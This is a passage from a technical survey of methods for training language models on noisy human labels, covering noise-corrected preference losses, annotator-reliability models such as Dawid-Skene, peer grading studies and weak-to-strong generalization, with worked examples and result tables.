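Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, argue that a developer can safely overestimate the error rate. They apply what amounts to forward correction to comparisons, and prove that an overestimate still leads to the right solution if the estimated rate is below 50%. But the proof assumes that every pair has one answer an error-free annotator would always choose. This assumption is reasonable when comparing a right and a wrong answer to a sum, but less so when comparing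 two sound explanations in different styles.

The two corrections also differ in how they treat comparisons where the learner's choice strongly contradicts the model. Ordinary DPO changes the model most on these comparisons, and Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' version changes it even more. In Wang and colleagues' version, the effect of these comparisons fades towards zero. This protects a model that is more accurate than its annotators, but it also blocks valid corrections when the model is confidently wrong.

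Wang and colleagues tested several methods on a public set of conversations with human preferences. GPT-5 judged the trained models' replies against those of the same models before preference training. These are the win rates, in percent, with and without extra random flips:

| Model and flips added | DPO | Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' correction | Wang and colleagues' correction |
|---|---|---|---|
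| Llama-3.2-3B, none | 85.4 | 88.0 | 90.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 40% | 69.8 | 84.4 | 85.6 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, none | 75.4 | 78.8 | 83.4 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, 40% | 58.2 | 68.1 | 73.0 |

The rows without added flips are more relevant because their errors came from real annotators. Both corrections helped there, though less than at 40%. These results don't show how much of the improvement came from undoing errors, because a corrected loss also changes how strongly each comparison affects the model.

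Results for reward models were less consistent. Wang and colleagues tested Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' correction on another dataset. It raised the win rate from 54.3% to 63.9% with Qwen-3-8B but lowered it from 68.9% to 63.6% with Llama-3.1-8B.

### Errors that depend on the item

All the formulas so far use the same error rates for every item in a class. They treat a proof with a missing minus sign and one with a subtle gap in its logic as equally likely to fool a learner. Real errors tend to cluster on hard items. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the automatic checkers that score models' answers in reinforcement learning. One checker, working without an answer key, wrongly rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

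Correcting for an average error rate can do harm when errors cluster, even if the rate is accurate. In the hypothetical course from the previous section, students were right 75% of the time on three quarters of the questions and 15% of the time on the rest, which were badly taught. If they compare right answers with wrong ones at the same success rates, the overall error rate is 40%. The corrected preference for the right answer is then (0.75 − 0.4)/0.2 = 1.75 on a well-taught question and (0.15 − 0.4)/0.2 = −1.25 on a badly taught one. Since a probability must lie between 0 and 1, training pushes the model towards certainty in the right answer on well-taught questions and in the wrong answer on badly taught ones.

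In theory, the solution is a separate matrix for each item, written T(x). *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) generalises the corrected loss in this way, and Natarajan and colleagues' formula is the special case in which the noise rate depends only on the class. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) also describes loss correction with T(x). For the badly taught questions, the true noise rate of 85% gives (0.15 − 0.85)/(1 − 1.7) = 1, which restores the right answer. But a developer who knows that 85% of students are wrong about a question already knows the answer, and an 85-to-15 vote alone is as consistent with a noise rate of 15% as with one of 85%.

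Wang and colleagues suggest assuming a single error rate at least as high as the rate on the noisiest item. Their method requires the assumed rate to be below 50%, so it excludes any question that most learners get wrong.

Other methods use signs that a particular comparison is unreliable. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, adjusts the Bradley-Terry formula for how well an annotator is likely to judge each comparison. The resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did. The adjustment requires some prior knowledge of what annotators can judge, and the next section covers attempts to estimate that for each person.

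*RE-PO* (2025) gives each comparison a hidden yes-or-no variable for whether its label is right. Suppose 80% of labels are right overall, and the current model gives the learner's choice a 10% chance of being the better answer. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this label is right is (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9), or 31%. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) instead uses a second training objective to learn a weight for each comparison. The Bayes calculation depends on the model's own estimate of which answer is better, so if the model has the same misconception as most learners, the correct minority labels will look like errors.

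Correction has also helped in reinforcement learning where an automatic scorer marks each answer right or wrong. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (*Noise-corrected GRPO*, 2025) studied a method that generates several answers to a question and compares each answer's score with the group's average. Random errors shrink the score differences between right and wrong answers by the factor 1 − a − b, which is also Natarajan and colleagues' divisor. The weaker signal counts for less against the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so training settles at a lower accuracy. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models and corrected for them, which improved accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and 1.5 in coding.

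Gupta and Joshi caution that this set-up left out clipping, a common limit on how far each update can change the model. In a short test, adding clipping back improved a noisy, uncorrected run by about six points, so some of the damage may have come from leaving it out.

Gupta and Joshi conclude from the studies they reviewed that the structure of errors matters more than their rate, and that researchers have tested most remedies against only one kind of error.

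## The view that each person's reliability can be estimated

People who favour estimating each person's reliability object that a single error rate for a whole class wastes information, because it treats the best and worst students alike. A student who is nearly always right should outweigh several who are guessing, and if another student always marks two points too high, the developer can subtract the two points. They also argue that the developer can identify the reliable students without an answer key, because accurate people tend to agree with each other, while careless people disagree with everyone.

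### How much one vote should count

By Bayes' rule, an independent vote from someone who is right with probability p multiplies the odds on their answer by p/(1 − p). Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so the best weight for a vote between two options is

weight = log[p / (1 − p)].

A learner who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, and an expert who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20. Five agreeing learners have a combined weight of 2.03, so the expert still outweighs them. Six have a combined weight of 2.43, slightly more than the expert's. If six learners accept a proof that the expert rejects, and the proof was equally likely to be correct or flawed beforehand, the chance that it is correct is 56%. In an ordinary majority vote, two learners would be enough to outvote the expert.

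Someone who guesses has a weight of zero. If a person's accuracy is below 50%, their weight is negative, so an acceptance from a learner who is wrong 70% of the time is evidence against the proof. The calculation assumes independent errors. With a correlation of even 0.1, the six learners count as roughly four, and the expert's judgment outweighs theirs.

### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

To use these weights, a developer has to know p for every person. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate it from the labels alone. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), their original problem was to work out patients' true responses from recorded answers. Each person's accuracy is easy to calculate once the true answers are known, and vice versa, so the algorithm starts with a guess and alternates between the two calculations.

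Here are five invented learners' verdicts on six proofs, with the estimated chance that each proof is correct after one and two rounds:

| Proof | Ana | Ben | Cal | Dee | Eli | Majority | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 98% | 99.6% |
| 2 | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 2% | 0.4% |
| 3 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | 98% | 99.6% |
| 4 | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 2% | 0.4% |
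| 5 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | 93% | 99.4% |
| 6 | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 76% | 99.2% |

The first step scores everyone against the majority. Ana and Ben agree with it on five proofs out of six, and the others on four. The second step recounts the votes, weighting each person's by that accuracy. Each vote from Ana or Ben now multiplies the odds in its favor by 5, and each vote from the others by 2. The odds that proof 6 is correct are therefore (5 × 5) to (2 × 2 × 2), a probability of 76%, which overturns the majority's verdict. When the algorithm scores everyone against the new estimates, Ana and Ben rise to 93%, Cal falls to 53%, and Dee and Eli fall to 55%. The next count raises the probability that proof 6 is correct to 99.2%.

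That certainty has little support, because Ana and Ben would have produced the same table if they had copied from each other or if the same lecture had misled them both about proof 6. A later section covers the proofs that no analysis of agreement can rule out either possibility.

The example uses a simplified version with one accuracy per person, which *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) calls the one-coin model. The full algorithm estimates a confusion matrix for each person, which is the previous section's transition matrix with one copy per annotator. Write Cⱼ(t, k) for the probability that annotator j gives label k to an item whose true label is t, and π(t) for the overall share of items with true label t. The two steps are then:

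- Items: the chance that an item's true label is t is proportional to π(t) multiplied by Cⱼ(t, k) for every annotator j who labelled it, where k is the label that j gave.
- People: Cⱼ(t, k) is the share of j's items with true label t that j labelled k, counting each item in proportion to its current chance of being t. π(t) is the average of those chances over all items.

A matrix can distinguish harsh markers from generous ones. If a learner rejects 30% of correct proofs but accepts only 2% of flawed ones, an acceptance multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by 35 (0.7/0.02), while a rejection multiplies the odds that it is flawed by only about 3 (0.98/0.3).

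*A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018) explains that the algorithm's estimates are only locally optimal, meaning that no small adjustment would improve them, but a different starting guess can lead to a different answer. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) points out that the algorithm also assumes that people behave consistently throughout and that, for a given true label, their errors are independent.

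Two successors also modelled the items themselves. Raykar and colleagues (2010), in *Learning from Crowds*, estimated the annotators' error rates together with a classifier that predicts the label from the item. The classifier's prediction works like one more vote. Whitehill and colleagues' GLAD model (2009) gives each person an ability score and each item a difficulty score. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes that GLAD has fewer parameters to estimate than Dawid-Skene but assumes symmetric errors, so it cannot distinguish harsh markers from generous ones.

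In GLAD, the probability of a right answer is σ(ability × easiness), and easiness is always positive. As an item gets harder, a competent learner's accuracy therefore falls towards 50% but never below it. The model can represent questions that make everyone guess, but not questions on badly taught material, where most of the class confidently gives the same wrong answer.

### Peer grades on Coursera

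Marks need a different model, because a grader can be consistently a few points too generous. Piech, Do and colleagues (2013), in *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs*, studied two runs of an online Stanford course on human-computer interaction, in which 7,240 students gave each other's design work 63,199 grades. Their basic model is

mark = true score + grader's bias + random error with variance 1/τ,

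where τ is the grader's reliability, expressed as a precision. Suppose two students give a submission 90 and 64. The first is usually six points generous, with random errors of about 5 points, and the second is unbiased, with random errors of about 10. The corrected marks are 84 and 64, and the first counts four times as much because its variance is a quarter of the other's. The combined score is 80, while a plain average would be 77.

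Each student graded about five submissions per assignment, too few to give a reliable estimate of any one grader's bias. The model therefore assumes that biases are scattered around zero, and a grader's estimate moves away from zero only as evidence accumulates. If biases are typically about 5 points and random errors about 10, a grader whose first four marks average 8 points too high gets an estimated bias of only 4.

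Piech and colleagues also tried estimating a grader's reliability from the grader's own score on the assignment. This requires estimating two numbers for the whole class instead of one per grader. Students with higher scores were generally more reliable, although the very best were slightly less accurate than those just below them. Students who rushed were unreliable and graded a little generously.

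To test the models, Piech and colleagues used a few submissions per assignment that had received about 160 student marks each. They repeatedly drew four of those marks at random and estimated the score from them. These are the typical errors in percentage points:

| Course | Median of the four marks | Correcting bias | Adding individual reliability | Tying reliability to own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
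| First run | 7.95 | 5.42 | 5.40 | 5.30 |
| Second run | 6.43 | 4.84 | 4.81 | 4.73 |

Correcting for bias produced about 95% of the improvement, and modelling each student's reliability added almost nothing. In simulations, modelling reliability made a notable difference only when each student graded more than ten assignments. The 95% figure may overstate the benefit of correcting for bias, because the bias model also used the overall distribution of scores, which the median ignored. Collecting a fifth mark per submission reduced the first run's error to 4.19, a much larger improvement than any from modelling reliability.

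The "true" score in this test was the average of the students' own marks. Piech and colleagues chose it over the staff grade because they thought disagreements with staff came mostly from ambiguities in the rubric. But they also cite an estimate that 43% of the course's submissions received a peer grade more than ten points from the staff grade. Measured against the student average, the median was off by that much only 19% of the time in the first run. If most students overlook the same design flaw, the average won't reflect it, and the test will record no error. The model can't detect such shared errors either, because it assumes that biases average out to zero.

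Grading some papers in advance can reveal a bias that all the graders share. Chakraborty, Jindal and Nath (2018), in *Incentivizing Effort and Precision in Peer Grading*, estimated each student's bias and reliability from how they graded papers that staff had already marked. They tested the method in a programming class where students competed for money, and by the third round the peer marks were too low by an average of about 15% of the total. The median peer mark was wrong for 4 of 27 short quizzes, while the new method was wrong for 1 of 42. The two methods were tested on different groups of students, and the new one also rewarded careful grading, so the bias correction may not explain the whole difference.

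### A course where the plain average did as well

Sajjadi, Alamgir and von Luxburg (2015), in *Peer Grading in a Course on Algorithms and Data Structures*, ran a harder test of these models at the University of Hamburg. Over a semester, 219 students solved 19 exercises in groups of up to three. They then marked other groups' solutions using a sample solution and a list of common errors. Most submissions received about six peer marks, and teaching assistants also graded every submission.

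Sajjadi and colleagues tried the bias-and-reliability model both on single exercises and across the whole semester. They also tried several methods based on rankings, and versions that learned from some of the assistants' grades. None improved satisfactorily on the mean peer mark as a predictor of the assistants' grades. On artificial data, however, the semester-long model had needed only four marks per submission to be as accurate as the mean of nine.

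The researchers ruled out several explanations. Each student had given about 57 marks, which should have been enough to estimate reliability. The models still beat the mean when the researchers used artificial data that broke the models' statistical assumptions, and when they added noise to imitate inconsistent assistants. Very few students seemed to be marking at random.

The kind of errors that students made is a better explanation. Few students had a bias of more than a tenth of the available marks, so there was little bias to correct. The large errors came from students not understanding the material. Peers gave moderate or high marks to some solutions that the assistants gave zero, typically because many reviewers had missed the mistake and awarded full marks. From the marks alone, such a solution looks just like a correct one. The mean was already good on easy exercises, and on difficult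 ones these failures outweighed all other errors.

Correcting for bias can even make the estimated grades less accurate. Students who did well on their own homework tended to give lower marks, which Sajjadi and colleagues attribute to these students finding more flaws. A model that treats those low marks as strictness raises them, so the flaws these students found count for less. Using exam results as a measure of reliability improved the semester-long model only marginally, and it was still not significantly better than the mean.

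They suggest that peer grading may work better where marks depend on taste rather than understanding, as in design. But the two studies also judged peer grading by different standards, and the design course was compared with its students' own consensus, which is a much easier test.

### Learning reliability while training the model

All these methods need several people to judge the same item, or a set of checked items, so they suit chatbot ratings badly. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, get around this by estimating reliability during supervised fine-tuning, with the model's own predictions taking the place of other people's labels. For a question with K possible answers, the probability that annotator i gives answer y is

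P(y from annotator i) = βᵢ × P(y from the model) + (1 − βᵢ)/K.

The formula treats each label as a mixture of the model's answer and a random guess. The weight on the model's answer is βᵢ, which lies between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model and every βᵢ together to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. βᵢ rises for people whose labels fit what the model is learning and falls for the others.

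Suppose there are four options and the model gives the recorded answer a probability of 10%. If the annotator's β is 0.9, the label has 78% of the effect on the model it would have in ordinary fine-tuning. If β is 0.1, that falls to 4%.

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with real annotators. These are the accuracies, in percent, of a language model with 250 million parameters:

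| Task | One label per item: ordinary | One label per item: REALM | All labels: ordinary | All labels: majority vote | All labels: Dawid-Skene | All labels: REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | 84.7 | 92.4 | 84.6 | 84.9 | 91.6 | 93.5 |
| Toxic comments | 63.7 | 67.8 | 70.8 | 66.6 | 69.9 | 73.1 |
| Film reviews | 84.2 | 87.0 | 88.2 | 86.7 | 88.6 | 89.3 |
| Emotions | 62.1 | 62.5 | 61.3 | 61.6 | 60.6 | 61.5 |

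The first three groups were unusually mixed because the researchers kept only the workers who agreed most and least with the reference labels. The method made almost no difference on the emotion labels, which came from trained raters of similar quality. A class of learners at about the same level would probably benefit just as little.

In the simulated tests, three annotators divided the questions between them. In the hardest version, one was right 90% of the time and the other two were each right 10% of the time. When their errors were random, REALM raised the average accuracy of a 780-million-parameter model from 47.1% to 64.4%. Across all the simulations, it beat ordinary fine-tuning in 152 of 162 configurations.

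When each annotator always made the same kind of mistake, the average gain for the larger model fell from 17.3 points to 4.8. Much of that fall is probably an artefact of how the wrong answers were chosen. Each annotator's wrong answer was a fixed number of places after the right one, returning to the start of the list after the last option. With only two or three options, this meant that at least one of the three annotators gave the right answer when they were supposed to make a mistake. On the three datasets with more than three options, the gain was 6.9 points with systematic errors and 7.4 with random ones.

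These mistakes were personal biases, however, and the two weak annotators favoured different wrong answers. The right answer was therefore still the most common label, with 37% of the total, compared with 30% for each of the two main wrong answers.

### Annotators who are wrong more often than chance

With two options, a β of zero means a coin toss, and the formula allows nothing lower. An annotator who is right 10% of the time is actually very informative, because reversing every label would make it 90% accurate. REALM can only ignore such a person. A Dawid-Skene matrix can describe them exactly:

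| | Marked correct | Marked flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Truly flawed | 0.9 | 0.1 |

When this person marks a proof as flawed, the odds that it is correct go up ninefold.

This flexibility leaves the true answers ambiguous, because reversing all of them and swapping the rows of every matrix doesn't change the probability of the recorded labels. Choosing between the two versions therefore requires something beyond the labels, and an algorithm that starts from the majority vote will usually choose the one that agrees with the majority. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested an unreliable majority on PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense. All three simulated annotators labeled every question, and the two weak ones were again wrong 90% of the time. A model trained on Dawid-Skene's labels scored 35.1%, compared with 64.8% for REALM.

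REALM's success here is surprising, because the two weak annotators supplied most of the labels and usually gave the same wrong answer. Treating them as reliable and the good annotator as a guesser would have fitted the labels better. REALM probably succeeded because the model's knowledge from before fine-tuning made the good annotator's labels easier to fit at the start. Two results with one label per question support this reading. Learning β more slowly reduced accuracy on PIQA to about 41%, because the model had absorbed the errors before the weights could adjust. When nine weak annotators joined the good one, accuracy fell to 43.6%, which is worse than guessing.

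An honest learner is rarely wrong about everything. Someone who works through sums from left to right gets 6 + 4 × 5 wrong but 4 × 5 + 6 right, and a single reliability score averages over the two. Ghiasvand and colleagues also tested a version with a separate β for each annotator on each task, which beat ordinary fine-tuning in all 27 configurations. To use this in a course, a developer would first have to divide the material into topics narrow enough to separate those two sums.

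### Reliability in preference comparisons

The Bradley-Terry formula can take a reliability for each annotator too. Liu and colleagues describe the usual version, which multiplies the difference in scores by the annotator's own β:

P(annotator j prefers A to B) = σ(βⱼ × [r(A) − r(B)]).

A β of 1 gives the ordinary formula, and β has no upper limit. When A leads by one point, an annotator with a β of 3 chooses it 95% of the time, and one with a β of 0.2 chooses it just 55% of the time. If the lead were 20 points, even the annotator with a β of 0.2 would choose correctly 98% of the time.

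An older model, Crowd-BT (2013), instead assumes that with probability q, annotator j reports the choice the ordinary formula predicts, and otherwise reports the opposite. With a q of 0.7, the annotator is right at most 70% of the time, however obvious the answer. This suits someone who clicks carelessly, while multiplying the difference suits a learner who notices gross errors but misses subtle ones. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) describes both models.

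Hosseini and colleagues let β go negative, so that training can reverse the choices of someone who consistently prefers the worse option. Their method has the same ambiguity as Dawid-Skene, because reversing all the scores and all the βs fits the choices equally well. It relies on reliable annotators outnumbering reversed ones, and in synthetic tests where they did, it found the right direction about 99% of the time. The full tests used simulated robot-control tasks, not language models.

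*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies Dawid-Skene to language models, using comparisons that annotators judge as A, B or a tie. The method discards probable ties and trains on the rest with DPO, giving more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree. It did better than standard methods in the paper's experiments. Disputed comparisons still get at least half the maximum weight, and unanimous votes get the most, even when everyone has the same misconception.

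*RE-PO* also estimates each annotator's reliability. In the previous section's example of its Bayesian check on individual labels, a label that contradicted the model had a 31% chance of being right if the annotator was right 80% of the time. If the annotator were right 95% of the time, that chance would rise to 68%, enough for the label to override the model's prediction.

Filtering produced modest gains in at least one test. In *Users as Annotators* (2025), a model trained with DPO on users' comparisons outscored the same model without that training on 52% of prompts. When the researchers filtered the comparisons first, the figure rose to 56%. A reward model did the scoring, so this is only indirect evidence of better answers.

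*PEBS* (2026) corrects numerical ratings for differences in how people use the scale, since one person's 70 may be another's 85. It fits a separate correction for each rater, then shrinks the corrections much as Piech and colleagues' model shrinks biases. Shrinkage matters for data like the Berkeley tutor's, because a few high ratings could come from a generous student or from a run of good explanations.

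Liu and colleagues criticise the single β because the same annotator may judge some kinds of prompt well and others badly. Some newer models let β vary with the type of prompt or the annotator's background. Each refinement means estimating more unknowns from the same few ratings. Learners' reliability is also harder to estimate because it should change as they study.

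## The view that a capable model sees past bad labels

The methods described so far correct learners' labels or weight them. Some researchers think a capable model needs much less help from its annotators. Its pretraining data contains far more mathematics than any class covers, and it may already represent the difference between right and wrong answers better than the learners do. The labels then only have to show which task the developer wants done, such as sorting answers by correctness and not by length, and they could still do that if 30% of them were wrong.

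Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) gave this view its usual form in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. A weak supervisor is a person or small model whose labels are less accurate than the model in training could be. They argued that "we simply need the weak supervisor to elicit what the strong model already knows", not to teach it anything new. For instance, a model that can write complicated code should also represent whether the code does what the user asked. They acknowledged the objection that ordinary training pushes the model to reproduce the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones.

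### The performance gap recovered

Experiments with people are slow, so Burns and colleagues used small models as the supervisors. For each task, they trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, with some mistakes. They then fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

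PGR = (accuracy after training on weak labels − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy after training on correct labels − supervisor's accuracy).

A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would with correct labels. In one test with photographs, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time, and the strong model was right 64.2% of the time when trained on the supervisor's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones. It therefore gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 percentage points over its supervisor, a PGR of 0.42. The strong model had been pretrained without labels.

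The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. On chess puzzles, the share of the gap recovered could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors.

The strong models did worst at reward modelling, where they usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Training them first on the text of the chatbot replies, without people's preferences, raised that figure by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Burns and colleagues could not explain why the models did so much better on language tasks. The difference matters here because developers would normally use learners' comparisons to train a reward model.

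Another of their results suggests that weak labels can improve a model's internal representations even when its answers still contain the supervisor's errors. On a subset of the language tasks, they used correct labels to train a linear classifier on the strong model's internal activations, and it was right 72% of the time. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%. Fine-tuning the full model on correct labels reached 82%.

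### Letting the model overrule a label

The most successful remedy on the language tasks was an auxiliary confidence loss, which gives weight to the strong model's own answers. On a yes-or-no question, ordinary fine-tuning moves the model's probability towards the supervisor's. The confidence loss moves it towards a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × model's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1.

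Suppose the supervisor gives a flawed proof a 90% chance of being correct, while the strong model gives it 30%, which rounds to 0. Ordinary fine-tuning would pull the model up towards 90%. With α = 0.75, the value Burns and colleagues used for their largest models, the target is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0 = 22.5%, so training makes the model slightly more confident that the proof is flawed. With α = 0.5, the target would be 45%, and the model would still move towards the mistake. α starts at zero and rises to its full value over the first fifth of training, so the model first learns the task from the supervisor's labels.

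With the smallest supervisor and the largest strong model, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the model copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. It slightly worsened smaller models' results. The loss helps only if the model is usually right when it disagrees with its supervisor, as with the earlier corrections that discount labels the model contradicts. The rounding also assumes that the balance of answers is known. Burns and colleagues set the threshold so that half of each batch counted as "yes", which suited their balanced datasets but would not suit a class in which most proofs are correct.

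### Which errors a model filters out

Strong models often outperformed their supervisors even without the confidence loss. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explained how this can happen when a model predicts numbers, such as marks. They proved that

strong model's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

Error is the average squared distance from the truth, and misfit is the average squared distance between the trained model's predictions and the supervisor's labels. The model's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit.

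The proof represents each possible set of predictions as a point, with similar predictions close together. The predictions that the strong model can produce form a region, which the theorem assumes is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside. The truth lies in this region, but the supervisor's labels may lie outside it. Training takes the model to the point in the region closest to the labels. From there, the directions to the truth and to the labels must be at least 90 degrees apart, since otherwise a small step towards the truth would also bring the model closer to the labels. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the labels to the truth is then at least the sum of the trained model's squared distances to each.

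Suppose that students marking essays give long ones 3 points too many and short ones 3 points too few. They also make errors of 4 points in either direction, in a pattern that the model cannot represent. Their average squared error is 9 + 16 = 25, so their typical error is 5 points. If the model can represent length, it fits the students' marks most closely by copying the length bias and dropping the other errors. Its marks then differ from the students' marks by 4 points and from the correct marks by 3. More essays marked in the same way would not reduce that 3-point error.

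In experiments on the properties of molecules, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain closely followed the misfit, but the bound did not hold exactly. On a dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fat, the best strong model had an error of 1.07, higher than the supervisor's error minus the misfit, which was 0.90. The theorem allows for such a difference when the model cannot quite represent the truth or sees only a limited number of labels. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification, which covers verdicts such as "correct" and "flawed".

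A developer can measure the misfit without any correct labels, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how much the model has improved. Charikar and colleagues also swapped the two models, so that the worse one learned from the better one's labels, and the misfit then measured how much accuracy was lost. If a model disagrees with a class on 30% of the class's proofs, a developer can't tell from that figure alone which of them is right.

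Burns and colleagues used science questions to test how different kinds of label errors affect a strong model. In one version, the supervisor worked from a subset of the strong model's own features, so the strong model could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly, and it was barely more accurate than the supervisor. In another, the labels had the same number of errors, but these were random, and the strong model became far more accurate than its labels. When the researchers randomly flipped some of the first supervisor's labels, the strong model ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, because it filtered out the random errors but learned the systematic ones.

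A model may pick up errors that learners share more easily than it picks up a small model's errors. In the main experiments, larger models copied their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller ones did, but Burns and colleagues warn that models pretrained on human writing may be much better at imitating people than at imitating other models. For example, working through a sum from left to right is a simple rule, and a model's training data probably includes many people who follow it. Burns and colleagues proposed checking the results by having third-grade children supervise the strongest available models.

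The amount of training also matters. With unlimited weak labels, ordinary fine-tuning should make the model copy its supervisor perfectly. In reward modelling, when the supervisor was much weaker than the model, accuracy rose at first and then fell before the model had seen all the data once. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain why, using simple linear models. The model needs enough weak labels to learn the signal, but too many let it reproduce the supervisor's noise. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training for too long, and says the supervisor's confidence should match its accuracy.

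### Patterns that stop holding

Some errors come from relying on a shortcut that worked in earlier examples. Cows usually appear in pastures and camels in deserts, so a supervisor that has seen few exceptions may rely on the background and mislabel a cow on sand. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) examines whether a strong model overcomes such mistakes. The answer depends on the share of exceptions in the supervisor's training data and in the data the supervisor labels.

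If the shares are equal, the strong model always outperforms its supervisor once it has enough labels. As the difference between them grows, the gain tends to shrink, and the strong model can fail to improve even with unlimited labels. The proof covers a simplified regression problem, but experiments on image classification followed the same pattern.

A course can easily create this mismatch. If nearly every textbook problem containing the word "altogether" calls for addition, students may learn to add whenever they see it. Their labels would be fairly accurate on similar problems but much worse on the varied problems from elsewhere that a developer might want labeled.

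Liu, Dong and Lei propose retraining the strong model on the examples it is most confident about after the first round, with a loss that tolerates some wrong labels. This consistently improved results across ten pairs of models, without anyone having to identify the exceptions.

### Choosing which labels to use

A developer can try to train on only the good weak labels. Burns and colleagues kept only the labels the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when about 60% of the labels were right, but stopped helping when around 70% to 80% were right. The language learners in Yoo and colleagues' study were right about three quarters of the time.

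Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, look inside the supervisor. They take the internal activations of a small model as it finishes an answer, and train a second small network to predict from them whether the answer is right. That network learns from questions with known answers, then scores the supervisor's answers to new questions. The strong model trains only on the answers with the highest scores. These are the accuracies, in percent:

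| Task and models | Supervisor | Strong model, untrained | Random weak labels | Highest-scoring weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3 1.7B to 8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

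Randomly chosen weak labels already produced most of the improvement in the first two rows, although the mathematics supervisor could solve fewer than one problem in twenty. In the third row, selected weak labels beat correct ones because the method also chose better puzzles. When the researchers kept the same puzzles and replaced every label with the official answer, the model scored 43.6%, almost the same as with the selected weak labels.

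Nobody can read a student's internal activations, so the method cannot be applied directly to learners. Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work. Their scores became less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

One method for preference comparisons more closely resembles feedback from a class of learners, because its labels come from a small model trained on people's choices. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbic (2026) train this model on some human comparisons and then have it label other pairs of replies. A larger model trains on those labels, each weighted by the difference between the small model's scores for the two replies. With 20% of the human annotations, this method outperformed standard DPO with all of them.

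The small model probably gives low weight to pairs where people's choices follow no clear pattern, which would remove some scattered errors. But an error that many people share is a clear pattern, so the weighting could strengthen it, as correcting for an assumed noise rate does.

### Doing without annotators

If the model already represents the right answers, a developer might not need annotators' labels at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization, which searches for the set of labels that makes the most sense to the model as a whole. A candidate set D receives the score

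U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D).

P(D) measures mutual predictability. For each example, the pretrained model estimates the probability of that example's label given all the other examples and their labels, and P(D) is the sum of the logs of these probabilities. I(D) counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum that are both marked true. The weight α usually starts at 50.

Here are four ways to label four claims, with invented probabilities:

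| Labelling | 6 + 4 × 5 = 26 | 6 + 4 × 5 = 50 | 2 + 3 × 4 = 14 | 2 + 3 × 4 = 20 | Probability of each label given the others | I(D) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply first | true | false | true | false | 0.95 | 0 | −10.3 |
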